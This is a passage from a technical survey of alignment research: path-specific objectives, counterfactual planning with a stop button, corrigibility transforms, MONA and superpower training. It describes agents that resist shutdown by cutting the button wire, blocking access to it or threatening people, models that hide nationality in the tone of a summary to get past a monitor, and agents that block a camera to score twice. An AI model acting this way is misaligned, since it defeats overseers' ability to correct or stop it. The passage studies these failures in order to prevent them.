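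Removing the incentive to control a delicate variable makes the policy safe only if the variable is also *stable*, meaning that side effects of unrelated actions are unlikely to harm it. A stable variable is like a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet.

A *path-specific objective* counts only the effects of an action that reach the return without passing through the delicate variables. Let $a$ be the action under evaluation, $\bar a$ a default action, $\pi$ the policy for later steps, $Z$ the delicate variables, and $\varepsilon$ the chance factors. Up to a constant that does not depend on $a$, the objective is

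$$\mathcal{U}^{\text{path}}(a) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon)$$

This is the ordinary return from $a$, except that the delicate variables take the values $Z_{\bar a}$ they would have had under the default action.

The proof first deletes every arrow into the later delicate variables from the actions and the rest of the state. No directed path then runs from the action to $Z$, so by the graphical criterion there is no instrumental control incentive on $Z$. $Z$ now behaves as it would have under $\bar a$, which gives the formula. The substituted values must not depend, even indirectly, on the action under evaluation, because that dependence would restore the path.

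Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the path-specific objective with an agent that wants an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long route earns a reward of 1. The short route earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and walking into them achieves nothing. The agent can also push the person into the river, which earns 0 and clears the short route. The delicate variable is the person's position, which the objective holds at "on the path".

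The table shows the undiscounted total payoff of each of three plans. The last column includes a penalty of 11 for barging, which Farquhar and colleagues use to check behaviour but leave out of training.

| Plan | Ordinary return | Path-specific return | Return with a barging penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Barge, then take the short way | 10 | 0 | −1 |
| Barge, then take the long way | 1 | 1 | −10 |

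Ordinary training favours pushing the person aside and taking the short route. If the person's position is held fixed in the calculation, that plan earns no reward, because the short route stays blocked however hard the agent pushes.

The edit changes which ways of reaching the ice cream are worth using, but the agent's goal is still to reach it. Farquhar and colleagues tested an agent that took a random action 10 per cent of the time. When it accidentally barged the person into the river, it deliberately took the short way, because the person's position, which the edit holds fixed, was now "in the river". Its ordinary return averaged 1.43, or 0.9 with the barging penalty.

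The last row of the table shows a weakness in the objective. Barging for no reason and then walking round earns the same path-specific return as just walking round, because the objective removes the benefit of barging but doesn't penalize it. A discount for delay breaks the tie, but at $\gamma = 0.997$ barging first lowers the return by only 0.003.

### Two values of the same variable in one event

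Calculating $Z_{\bar a}$ is a counterfactual problem, and no experiment can settle it beyond a single time step. For example, the agent's location one step from now affects the reward through a path the objective keeps, and affects where the person goes next through a path the objective cuts. The calculation therefore requires the locations that result from both $a$ and $\bar a$ in the same event, with the same chance factors, but a real agent can be in only one of the two places.

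A simulator avoids the difficulty by running the event twice with the same random draws. A learned world model would first have to recover the chance factors. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) tests something close to this in tasks such as finding the heading that would have brought a boat to its mooring in the current it actually met. Replaying the observed event with a different command found a successful command in 35 to 69 per cent of events, compared with 9 to 25 per cent for an ordinary predictor with the same frozen weights. A planner with access to the simulator and the full starting state, but not the outcome, succeeded in 14 to 23 per cent, so the outcome evidently carried information about the current that the starting state lacked. These results concern skill and cover one different action at a time, whereas a path-specific objective has to combine two.

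Farquhar and colleagues offer three approximations. The most principled simulates what the delicate variables would do under a trusted default policy. A designer who cannot simulate the whole system can use a rule for how the delicate variables usually change, or freeze them at their current values. All three remove the path from the action to the delicate variables, but they differ in how realistic the substituted values are.

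### A recommender whose users still change

Farquhar and colleagues compared these approximations in a simulated recommendation system with ten types of user and ten types of article. Small neural networks choose the articles, and each click gives a reward of 1. Users visit more often if they click, and they become more interested in whatever they see. The networks learn by gradient descent to predict clicks. Every ten steps, copies of the best-scoring networks replace the worst-scoring ones, which favours networks whose users have become easy to predict.

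The researchers wanted the policy to have no incentive to influence users' preferences, but they allowed it to influence loyalty. They changed only the score used to select which networks to keep. They calculated one version of the score with users' original preferences, another with the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, and a third with preferences in which each user's interest in their favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

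Over 100 runs, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences by similar amounts, and the random-recommendation baseline did slightly better than the others. Accuracy fell only slightly, loyalty changed as much as before, and training took less than 15 per cent longer.

But preferences still drifted, even when the recommender chose articles at random, because the simulated users come to like what they see. An accurate recommender changes preferences faster because it keeps showing people the topics they already prefer. User preferences in this simulation are therefore not stable in the sense above, and removing the incentive to change them was not enough to protect them. Farquhar and colleagues say that a designer has no general way to prove stability, though one counterexample can disprove it.

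### Planning in a world where the stop button does nothing

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, edits the model an agent uses to choose each action. He separates the *learning world*, where the agent acts and gathers observations, from the *planning world*, a model the agent builds from those observations. In *counterfactual planning*, the designer deliberately makes the planning world wrong in some respect. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the learning world.

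One of Holtman's examples is an agent with an emergency stop button. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) says that, in circumstances where its designers want shutdown to work, such an agent must shut down on request and must not try to prevent the request.

1. It records what happens in the learning world and learns a rule that predicts the next state from the present state and an action.
2. It builds a planning world from the present state, the learned rule and its reward function. People in this world can press the button, but pressing it does not stop the agent.
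3. It finds the policy with the highest return in the planning world.
4. In the learning world, a separate mode switch reads "go" or "stop". On "go", the agent takes the action from step 3. On "stop", it does nothing from then on.
5. If the switch still reads "go" at the next time step, the agent builds a new planning world and plans again.

The switch turns to "stop" if the button is pressed, a time limit is reached, or the planning-world return is so high that it suggests the agent has become dangerously powerful.

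To see why the edit matters, suppose the mouse is 20 steps from the cheese, its maze is wired to a stop button, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button before the mouse arrives. The mouse can chew through the wire on the way, but that lengthens the trip to 25 steps.

| Route | Expected return if the button works in the planning world | Expected return if it does nothing there |
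|---|---|---|
| Straight to the cheese | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| Chew the wire first | 0.93 | 0.93 |

With an accurate model, the mouse chews the wire. In the edited model, the detour only wastes time, so the mouse leaves the wire alone, and the real button still works.

Holtman uses the same construction to protect corrections to the reward. A paperclip-making agent reads its reward function from an input terminal, and it can either make ten paperclips or type in a function that always returns a reward of $10^{10000}$. If later rewards depend on whatever function is in the terminal at the time, typing in the new function yields far more reward. Holtman reroutes the causal arrows in the planning world so that the function currently in the terminal determines all later rewards. Typing in a new function then adds no reward, and the agent loses the reward it would have received for making ten paperclips.

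Cutting one causal path can leave others. Holtman imagines an agent that considers threatening people until they help it make paperclips. The simulated people resemble real ones, so they are more likely to give in if they cannot reach the button. The agent can therefore still increase the number of paperclips by blocking access to the button, even though the button itself stops nothing in the planning world. Similarly, the agent is indifferent to the terminal's future signal but could still make paperclips from the terminal's metal. Holtman suggests putting the terminal far from the factory and supplying scrap metal closer by.

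He leaves another problem unsolved. The agent could build a second agent to help it, and that agent would probably have no stop button, because adding one would not produce more paperclips.

### What remains after the designer removes the edit?

Holtman's edit controls the mouse's choice at every decision without changing what the mouse values. If an engineer replaced the false planning world with an accurate one, the mouse would compare 0.93 with 0.47 and chew the wire on its next run, even though its reward function and its knowledge of the maze had stayed the same.

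By contrast, a policy trained in an edited model keeps what it learned after the edit is removed. If it learned to take the long way past the person on the path, it will still do so as long as nothing else changes. How well this behavior lasts through further learning depends on what the policy experienced.

Suppose the designer edits the dynamics so that pushing the person never moves them. In that model, a policy that won't use people as a means will behave identically to one that uses them whenever it works, because pushing never works. The training is therefore ambiguous between two goals, and Friedl and colleagues proved that a policy may learn the wrong one under this condition. If the policy has a memory and later discovers that real people do move when pushed, its behaviour could change without further training.

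Alternatively, the designer can let the push succeed and edit only the calculation of the return. The policy then sees the person fall in the river but earns no credit for clearing the way. Every such episode is a distinguishing situation in which barging earns less than walking round. This version gives better reason to expect a lasting change, although further training on the ordinary return would still reward barging with 10 and walking round with 1.

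The graphical criterion also applies only to optimal policies, and real training stops somewhere short of the optimum. In the edited maze, chewing the wire reduces reward by about 0.014, so if training stops within 0.02 of the optimum, a mouse that learned to chew wires before the edit could keep the habit. Brown and Young's experiments suggest that early habits persist.

Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, builds a similar cut into a reward for training. The agent can accept or refuse any update to its goal, including shutdown, at no cost. Write $a_1$ for an action taken while accepting updates and $a_0$ for the same action taken while refusing them. The new reward, which the agent pursues one step at a time, is

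$$R_C(s, a_i) = Q(s, a_0) + \delta \cdot \mathbb{1}[i = 1]$$

where $Q(s, a_0)$ is the predicted return on the original goal if the agent refuses updates, and $\delta$ is a small bonus for accepting them.

In the maze, a mouse that refuses shutdown would earn 0.94 by going straight to the cheese and 0.93 by chewing the wire first. With $\delta = 0.05$, a mouse that accepts shutdown scores 0.99 by going straight to the cheese and 0.98 by chewing the wire first. The mouse therefore goes straight to the cheese and stops if someone asks it to.

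Hudson proves that the new goal gives the agent no reason to resist updates and does not reduce performance before an update request arrives, provided that the original goal does not reward staying unchanged. In his gridworld experiments, agents trained the standard way resisted shutdown, while agents trained on the transformed reward accepted it. However, the transformed reward does not discourage the mouse from disabling the button if it can do so without losing reward, as with the pointless shove in the ice-cream example.

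### Policies trained with the path removed

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested in *MONA* whether removing an incentive during training changes what the trained policy does. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, cuts the path from actions to later rewards in the training objective and leaves the world unchanged. Each action earns its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later, but no credit for rewards from later steps. They use the graphical criterion to prove that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary reinforcement learning agent has one on all of them.

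In one experiment, a language model summarised loan applications without stating the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan using only its summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly and cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more sceptically for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, this model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA-trained model's performance hardly changed.

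This interventional test of the trained policy is stronger evidence than a low score on a monitor, because both models had learned to avoid the monitor's penalties. It shows that cutting the path during training can determine which information a policy's decisions depend on.

Camera Dropbox, a grid world from the same paper, is closer to the maze. The agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in, so an agent that blocks the camera with one box can score twice. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) used the released data to confirm the contrast between ordinary training and MONA. Policies from ordinary training cheated in 91.5 per cent of episodes, while policies trained with MONA never cheated and completed the task as intended in 99.9 per cent.

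Those figures rely on an overseer with perfect foresight. Heath replaced it with a learned classifier, and the best resulting policy never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to cheat. He trained the policy for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and mostly ran each configuration once.

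The cut also fails if the overseer's approval depends on what actually happens. When Farquhar, Varma and colleagues based approval on the decisions of a frozen copy of the loan model, the approval restored the causal path, and the model in training again learned to encode nationality, this time for the frozen copy to use. They also acknowledge that MONA removes the incentive that reinforcement learning creates but does not guarantee how the policy will behave, since a model may have learned other goals elsewhere. MONA also gives up good strategies that the overseer cannot recognise, as well as bad ones.

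Policies trained with the causal path removed did not cheat in these experiments, even though they still could. They may have stopped valuing the extra reward, or they may just never have learned how to get it. Starting Camera Dropbox with the camera already blocked would help distinguish these explanations, because a policy that then scored twice would still be pursuing the extra reward.

### Finding the link in a latent state

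None of these experiments cuts a link inside a learned latent state. In a system like Dreamer, a designer could try this by using the world model to generate two rollouts from the same latent state with the same random draws, one with the candidate action and one with the default. At each later step, the designer would replace the numbers that encode the delicate variable in the candidate rollout with those from the default rollout, then predict the reward from the edited state.

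This works only if the designer knows which numbers to replace. If the person's position also influences numbers that the designer leaves alone, the reward predictor can still respond to the push through them. This could easily happen, given how quickly the influence of Liu and Chen's patches spread to other dimensions. The combined state may also be one that no real situation would produce, with the unpredictable effects that Grant and colleagues describe.

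Some links are easier to cut because the designer wrote them. In Holtman's stop-button agent, the rule that stops the agent is part of the surrounding program, not the learned model, so the designer can leave it out of the planning world without understanding the latent state. He notes that the rest of the planning world can be almost a black box, provided that the reward function can read the equivalent of sensor signals from it. User preferences and a bystander's position are not explicitly defined in the code in this way. Farquhar and colleagues add that psychological states such as beliefs are hard to observe, and that choosing what to treat as delicate is an ethical decision.

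For the mouse that seeks the corner, the edit changes the reward predictor so that being in the corner raises the predicted reward only if the cheese is there. This edit alone has no effect while every maze has its cheese in the corner. Once splicing or a latent push puts the cheese elsewhere, the edited predictor gives no reward for an empty corner. Both methods need this correction when the predictor has learned to reward the corner instead of the cheese.

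## Can a policy be taught to track consequences it cannot yet cause?

Cutting a causal link removes a policy's reason to control something. *Superpower training* temporarily does the opposite by giving a policy actions in simulation that it can't take in reality. A mouse that cannot move the cheese never learns what it would gain or lose by moving it, so ordinary training leaves its preferences about where the cheese ends up to chance. A designer could let the mouse move the cheese in simulation and reward it correctly for the results. The mouse might then learn a goal that still holds if it later gains that ability outside simulation.

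For this to work, the mouse has to predict what follows when the cheese moves, value the result correctly, and act on both once it can move the cheese itself. Success at one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A burglar and a security guard make the same prediction about an unlocked door but value the result differently. A mouse that values cheese anywhere in the maze may still not know how to use a new ability to move it.

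### Lending a policy new abilities

*Inner Alignment via Superpowers* was posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2022 and came out of a training programme for alignment researchers. Jeremy Gillen, a co-author, defended it in the comments, but has since written that most of his work from before mid-2023 does not represent his current views on how difficult alignment is. The post describes a planned experiment, but no published results from it are known, so the case for the method rests on argument and evidence from related work.

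According to the post, goal misgeneralisation happens partly because policies come to value instrumental goals. For example, a child who loves lollipops learns that money buys them, and grows into an adult who is happy to have hundreds of dollars and no lollipops. Likewise, if the same action earns reward in many environments, a policy may come to value the action itself. The proposed remedy is to let the policy reach the intended goal without the intermediate steps, and reward it for doing so.

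In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' Keys and Chests environment, for example, the designer could let the policy open chests without keys. Brown and Young's account of preferences suggests leaving the keys in the maze during this training, because the policy will keep valuing a proxy as much as before if the proxy is absent from training.

The other cause is goal ambiguity. The post imagines a pupil who wants to be good at mathematics, works for good grades, then discovers that sneaking a calculator into tests raises them further. The remedy is to let the policy pursue its proxy as far as it can and then withhold the reward. The post argues that if the proxy still earns full reward whatever powers the policy is given, the fault lies in the reward, not in how the policy generalised from it.

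The planned experiment uses a grid world in which the agent's goal is to collect a coin. The candidate powers are moving the coin, teleporting, walking through walls and rewriting any cell of the grid. The experiment would compare an agent with a hard-coded model of the grid to one trained by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that uses no world model.

The agent with a model would eventually gain the much greater power to rewrite the model's picture of the world into the one the agent most wants. Its reward would depend on how closely this imagined world matched one where the agent had achieved the intended goal.

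None of these powers automatically corrects the corner-seeking mouse. If it can teleport, it will go to the top-left corner, where the cheese is, and collect the full reward, and it has no reason to move the cheese even if it can. The powers are more useful against proxies that a policy can pursue to excess. For example, a mouse that valued corners in general could build walls around itself to make a new corner and receive no reward for it.

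The post therefore adds a bias towards exploring states where the agent is unsure of the reward. An agent trained only on yellow coins should try creating yellow lines, find that they earn nothing, then try creating red coins and find that they earn reward. The mouse could explore usefully by moving the cheese out of the corner and then running to the corner. Doing this in 1 per cent of simulated episodes might not be enough, because ordinary training in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' corner mazes needed the cheese to be away from the corner in about 10 per cent of levels.

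### Imagination mode

A programmer can write a command that moves a coin in a grid world, but a learned world model has no such command. One commenter asked how to find the part of the model that corresponds to moving the coin in MuZero, an algorithm that plans with a learned model. The reply was a sketch of an "imagination mode" in which the powers are random directions in the latent space, so no one needs to locate the coin in the model.

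At random times during training, the policy gets $k$ extra actions. Each one pushes the latent state along a random direction $v_i$, which stays fixed for that period, by an amount $c_i$ that the policy chooses. In the earlier experiments with chosen pushes, researchers specified both the directions and the amounts. In pseudocode:

```
repeat:
    z ← latent state of a recorded situation
    powers_on ← true at random times, otherwise false
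    if powers_on:
        draw random directions v_1 ... v_k and keep them fixed

    for each of n steps:
        the policy chooses an ordinary action a
        z ← world_model(z, a)
        if powers_on:
            the policy chooses amounts c_1 ... c_k
            z ← z + c_1 v_1 + ... + c_k v_k

    score ← U(the sequence of latent states)
    update the policy towards choices that led to higher scores
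```

The function $U$ is a *utility function on latent states*. It takes a sequence of latent states and returns a number for how good the sequence is. The sketch assumes the designer already has a correct $U$.

Suppose the mouse is in a corridor with positions from 0 to 10. The latent state $z = (m, c)$ gives the positions of the mouse and the cheese. The mouse starts at 7 and the cheese is at 0, which represents the corner. The utility is 1 if the mouse and the cheese end at the same position and 0 otherwise.

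With $k = 1$, suppose the random direction is $v = (-0.6, 0.8)$, so each unit of push moves the mouse 0.6 to the left and the cheese 0.8 to the right.

1. The mouse tries a push of 1. The state becomes $(6.4, 0.8)$, which reveals what the power does.
2. It pushes by another 4. The state becomes $(4, 4)$, the mouse has its cheese, and the utility is 1.
3. In another rollout from the same start, it pushes by about 11.7 in total and reaches $(0, 9.3)$. It is in the corner, the cheese is almost at the other end, and the utility is 0.
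4. The update makes the choices in the successful rollout more likely.

In the next period the direction might be $(0.8, 0.6)$. A positive push would widen the gap between the mouse and the cheese, and a negative push would send the cheese through the wall, so the mouse does best to ignore the power and walk.

Because the direction keeps changing, no fixed push is reliably good. The policy has to find out what a push does and judge the result, so it must either remember earlier steps or receive the direction as an input. According to the thread, this forces the policy to learn to approximate the value of its actions' consequences. The policy also has to learn to walk, because it often has no powers. This answers a commenter's worry that an agent with a permanent power to teleport would teleport to the coin every time and learn nothing else.

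### Does the argument hold?

The case for superpower training has five premises:

1. Ordinary training leaves a policy's preferences undetermined among outcomes it cannot cause.
2. With extra powers, the policy will meet outcomes that separate the intended goal from its proxies.
3. The utility function scores those outcomes correctly.
4. The policy learns from these scores to pursue outcomes, not to follow rules about when to use a power.
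5. What it learns carries over to situations without powers, and to real powers greater than the simulated ones.

The experiments with moved coins and cheese support the claim that training can leave a goal undetermined. Commenters challenged most of the rest.

One objection is that the policy doesn't need the powers. They exist only in simulation, so a designer could apply them at random and train the policy in the resulting environments. Gillen agreed for policies without a world model, although he expected the method to scale better if the policy found its own adversarial examples. He thought the case for giving a policy the powers was stronger if it had a world model, because it could practise in nearly every state its model can represent and would then meet fewer unfamiliar states when it gained real abilities.

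Abdel Sadek and colleagues' results favour the objection, because their algorithm corrected the mouse's goal by moving the cheese, so the mouse never needed the power to move it. An algorithm that selects levels by regret can also search for situations that expose a proxy, so this advantage isn't unique to a policy that does its own searching.

But varied mazes teach the mouse only where to go after the cheese has moved, not whether to move it. If the mouse later becomes able to move the cheese, it will face a choice it has never practised, which superpower training could prepare it for.

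Another commenter worried that the policy would learn to use or avoid particular powers rather than to seek particular states. A respondent replied that training also includes rollouts without powers, so always using one would fail. They acknowledged that the policy might still seek the right states when it has powers and behave differently when it doesn't, but hoped that a single goal for both cases would be simpler to learn.

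Suppose that every rollout without powers has its cheese in the corner. The table shows the return of two policies, ignoring discounting.

| Policy | Training with powers | Training without powers | Real maze, cheese elsewhere, no powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always seeks the cheese | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Seeks the cheese when it has powers, otherwise runs to the corner | 1 | 1 | 0 |

These policies earn the same reward in training, so the outcome depends on what the network learns most easily. Friedl and colleagues studied the same kind of ambiguity, but here the two policies agree whenever powers are available. A designer could address it by withdrawing the powers partway through a rollout, after the cheese has moved. The mouse would then have to walk to the cheese in its new place, and running to the corner would earn nothing.

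According to the post, the method probably won't solve every such problem in an arbitrarily powerful policy, which might contain an internal optimiser that activates only in certain contexts.

Random latent directions may also not correspond to anything useful. In the corridor, both numbers had an obvious meaning, but Liu and Chen's networks use a latent state of 192 numbers. A random direction in that state would typically have only about a tenth of its length (the square root of 2/192) in the two numbers that encode the cheese's position. A push large enough to move the cheese by one square would usually change the rest of the state by about ten times as much, and might take it outside the model's normal range.

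With enough independent directions, the policy could combine pushes to cancel the unwanted changes, but it would need to learn to use up to 192 extra actions. Learned directions, such as those in Liu and Chen's experiment, look more promising than random ones. But a designer has to decide which changes to learn directions for, which removes much of the advantage of not having to identify the coin.

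One commenter also doubted that good behaviour at "capability level 1", plus good behaviour on a small training set at level 2, would generalise to level 1 million. The reply was that an agent that can edit a game's state in any way already has nearly unlimited power within the game. However, it acts from outside the game and cannot, for example, improve itself. A real system might gain that ability, and its world model might not represent the outcomes that matter.

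A commenter suggested a physical version in which a designer impairs a robot's strength or vision for most of its training and occasionally removes the impairment. The reply was that ordinary training would be enough for a weak robot, and that a superhuman one would be too dangerous to train this way. The commenter still thought the method could reveal problems on a special obstacle course before a robot reached customers. An advantage of this version is that the robot's restored strength or vision would have real consequences, whereas the model might wrongly predict the effects of interventions on its latent dynamics.

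### Who scores a state that nobody has visited?

The most important premise is that the utility function is correct in unvisited states. *Inner Alignment via Superpowers* assumes this openly. The method came from asking how a policy could still go wrong given a perfect specification of which worlds are good and bad.

Without that assumption, the powers could make matters worse. In the corridor, a utility function learned only from cheese at position 0 might give a score of 1 whenever the mouse is at position 0. The state $(0, 9.3)$ would then count as a success, and the power would help the mouse pursue the wrong goal more quickly. Extra powers make errors in the utility function easier to exploit because the policy can go directly to whichever state scores highest.

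Giving the mouse the power to move the cheese can also give it an instrumental control incentive on the cheese's position. That incentive is harmless, but a recommender with the power to edit its users' opinions would learn to edit them if doing so raised its score. The utility function would have to penalise such edits correctly, but opinions are hard to score because they are delicate in Farquhar and colleagues' sense.

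The companion post *Finding Goals in the World Model*, from the same 2022 programme, proposes obtaining the utility function from the world model. The proposed system has a large world model that learns by predicting observations. Once the model is good enough, one program finds its representation of a particular person, the operator, and estimates how that person would act. Another infers what the operator values. A search procedure then looks for actions whose predicted consequences score highly on the inferred utility function.

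The inference relies on a measure of how good the operator's policy $\pi$ is at achieving a candidate utility $U$, compared with policies $\pi'$ drawn at random. With logarithms to base 2, this can be written as

$$g(\pi \mid U) = -\log_2 \Pr_{\pi'}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] \geq \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U]\Big]$$

The fewer random policies match the operator, the higher $g$ is. Candidates also get a higher probability if they are simple:

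$$P(U) \propto 2^{-K(U)} \cdot 2^{\,g(\pi \mid U)}$$

where $K(U)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $U$.

Suppose a person steers the mouse through mazes where the cheese moves around, and always brings the mouse to the cheese. One random policy in 1,000 reaches the cheese as often as the person does, and half reach the corner as often as the person does. If "corner" takes two fewer bits to describe than "cheese", it starts with four times the weight. Dividing each starting weight by the fraction of random policies that match the person gives final weights of 1,000 for the cheese and $4 \times 2 = 8$ for the corner, a ratio of 125 to 1.

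Now suppose the cheese is always in the corner. One random policy in 1,000 matches the person on either measure, so the method favours the corner by 4 to 1. The method can recover the right goal only if the world model can predict what the person would do in mazes nobody has recorded. The proposal relies on the model learning this from all its information about the operator and other people.

*Finding Goals in the World Model* includes a small working example with a few possible utilities, policies and environments. Its authors did not know how to identify the computation that represents the operator in a neural network, or how to replace it with a different policy, which the formula requires. They also worried that the method might pick out chess programs, evolution or thermometers as more "intelligent" agents with simpler goals. If the model represents the world very differently from how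 people do, the preference for simplicity might also favour strange utilities. They had not decided how long the sequences of latent states should be.

Even with a correct utility function, a system could still learn the wrong goal. It could in principle search directly for the best actions without a trained policy, but an efficient search relies on learned shortcuts that predict which actions are worth considering, and those shortcuts could learn the wrong goal. *Inner Alignment via Superpowers* aims to correct these shortcuts. *Finding Goals in the World Model* underestimated how large a problem this kind of failure was for its approach, according to a later self-assessment.

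### Asking people about imagined behaviour

A more practical way to learn the scores is to show people imagined behaviour and ask them to judge it. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduces a method for this called ReQueST.

1. Train a model of starting situations and of how the environment changes, using recorded behaviour.
2. Use the model to construct trajectories that should be informative to label.
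3. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several reward networks on the labels and use their average prediction.
5. Repeat until the reward predictions are satisfactory, then let an agent plan with them.

To construct a trajectory $\tau$, ReQueST solves

$$\tau_{\text{query}} = \arg\max_{\tau}\; J(\tau) + \lambda \log p_\phi(\tau)$$

The second term favours trajectories that are realistic according to the model, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The method uses four versions of $J$ in turn to find trajectories on which the reward networks disagree, those with the highest predicted reward, those with the lowest, and those least like anything already labelled. Trajectories with high predicted reward reveal states to which the reward networks wrongly assign high reward, and which an agent would otherwise exploit.

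In one experiment, an agent had to reach a goal region in a square while avoiding a trap. It started at the lower left during training, far from the trap, but in the test it started at the upper right and had to get around the trap. The agent could move at most a hundredth of the square's width in one step, but with $\lambda = 0$ a query could show it jumping from its starting point to anywhere in the square.

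The reward networks first learned from the early demonstrations that moving up and to the right was good, because the goal lay in that direction from the starting position. The first high-reward queries therefore overshot the goal and ended in the far corner. Labeling these "neutral" corrected the mistake, and later high-reward queries clustered inside the goal region. Other queries reached the trap. The resulting agent avoided the trap in the test and reached the goal, while agents that learned from real trajectories in the training environment never succeeded.

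For the mouse, a similar query would show it sitting in an empty corner, and labeling that outcome "neutral" would correct the reward predictor before the policy trained on it. So people can correct a learned reward by judging consequences that an agent never caused and could not have caused so quickly. The evidence is about values as well as skill, because the incorrect reward had assigned a high value to the far corner. But the agent planned directly with the learned reward, so the experiment doesn't show that a separately trained policy would adopt the corrected goal.

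The setting was also favourable because Reddy and colleagues supplied the rules of movement and used a program with access to the true reward instead of a human judge. When they tested the agents in the training environment, ReQueST did no better than learning from real trajectories, and sometimes did worse.

Jumps to unreachable states did not help in a car-racing game where the model had to learn from images. Queries that ignored the learned dynamics were hard to understand, and showing only futures the model predicted worked best. A random push in a large latent space could cause the same problem, since people cannot reliably score a state they cannot interpret.

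*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied ReQueST to a first-person object-collection task, with real people supplying the labels. The method needed 160 person-hours of safe exploration to train the dynamics model and 10 person-hours of feedback on imagined behaviour to train the reward model. The agent learned the task well, and a conventional reinforcement learning algorithm behaved unsafely 3 to 20 times as often while learning it. Feedback took far less time than exploration, which suggests that people can feasibly score new situations when they can recognise what those situations show.

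### What a capable policy must be able to predict

A correct score is of little use to a policy that can't predict where its actions lead. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that policies that can achieve a wide range of goals must have learned to make such predictions, even if their designers never gave them a world model.

The theorem covers policies that receive a goal as an input. A goal may be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one square and then another, or a choice between such sequences. Suppose that for every goal of this kind, the policy's probability of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Then its choices determine an estimate $\hat P$ of the probability $P$ that an action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

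$$|\hat P - P| \leq \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof recovers the estimate by giving the policy choices between two incompatible goals. For example, a mouse might succeed either by slipping on a damp square at most three times in ten attempts or by slipping more than three times. A competent mouse pursues the goal it is more likely to achieve, so repeating the choice with different numbers narrows down the probability of a slip.

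If the true probability of slipping is 0.1 and $\delta = 0.1$, the formula gives a maximum error of about 0.04 for goals of up to 101 steps. For goals of up to 2 steps, the maximum error is about 0.45, which is so large that the estimate tells us almost nothing. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the immediate result of its next action need not have learned these probabilities.

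They tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to achieve longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to stochastic policies, partially observed environments and less general agents.

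The theorem supports superpower training's claim about prediction, but it doesn't cover what a policy values. The policy is given its goal, so one that satisfies the theorem could be equally good at reaching the cheese and the corner. The theorem doesn't determine which one the policy would pursue without an instruction.

Even for prediction, the theorem's guarantee covers only actions the policy can already take. If the mouse will one day be able to move the cheese, the theorem does not show that it knows what moving the cheese would do. The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which is false in a maze where the mouse cannot move the cheese, because it can never reach a state with the cheese elsewhere. Letting the mouse move the cheese in simulation would make those states reachable. A mouse that became good at a wide range of goals there would have had to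 learn how those states work.

### Learning from someone else's experiments

A policy may also learn about causes by watching others act. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained agents only to imitate recordings of an expert. They then tested whether the agents could use causal links that never appeared in the recordings.

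In one experiment, five variables influenced each other in a pattern that changed every episode. The expert first set each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. In the recordings of the expert, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly, but in the test D had the strongest influence on E, and the agent had to make E large.

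The agents experimented as the expert had, discovered the new link and used it, earning close to the best possible reward. Their choices were closer to optimal than those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value of E. In a version with ten variables, of which five were relevant in any episode, agents also learned to experiment only on the relevant ones, including in combinations that never appeared in the recordings.

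The agents had therefore learned a general method for finding out what an action does, not just a list of known effects. A policy with such a method might work out how to use a new ability soon after gaining it. But setting D was a familiar action, and only its effect on E was new. The agents also had to experiment during the test, since observation alone was not enough. The goal was part of the input, so the result shows that the agents could predict and act, but it doesn't test what they valued.

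In another experiment by Lampinen and colleagues, an agent can change objects in some trials but not in others. In each episode, it earns reward for choosing the object that is unique in colour, shape or texture, but it does not know which feature matters. For three trials it has a magic wand that changes an object's features, so it can make an object unique in one way and see whether choosing it earns reward. In the final trial it has no wand and must choose among objects that are each unique in a different way. The agents learned to use what they had discovered with the wand when they no longer had it, and succeeded with new combinations of features.

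This is some evidence against the worry that a policy will do the right thing only while it has a power. But the comparison is imperfect, because the agents imitated an expert and had the wand at the start of every test episode, whereas superpower training would take the power away after training and rely on the policy's goal staying the same.

The result most relevant to valuing came from a version of the task without the wand. During training, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture at once, so an agent earned the same reward whichever feature it pursued. Lampinen and colleagues also trained the agents to predict verbal explanations that mentioned only one feature. When they later separated the features, each agent tended to choose the object that was unique in the feature its explanations had mentioned, such as shape.

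This passes the choice test without any distinguishing situations in training, because what the agents predicted changed which feature they pursued. Friedl and colleagues' result allows for this, since the explanations biased the learning method towards one of the goals that the reward did not distinguish. For the mouse, a designer might train the policy to predict "you earned this by reaching the cheese" whenever it reached the cheese in the corner. The mouse would not need to move the cheese or see it anywhere else, but the designer would still need to know that the cheese was what mattered and find a way to convey that during training.

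## Are learned world models accurate enough under intervention?

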